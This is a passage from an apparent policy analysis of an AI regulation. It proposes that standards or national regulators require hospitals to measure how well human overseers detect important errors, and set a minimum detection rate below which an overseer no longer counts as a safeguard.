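Some of this vagueness is justified because the Act covers recruitment, policing and border control as well as health care, and no single test would suit all of them. Technical standards or national regulators could supply the detail for each field. For a hospital, they could require a measured detection rate for the most important errors, the date of the last measurement, and a minimum rate below which the hospital may no longer count the overseer as a safeguard.
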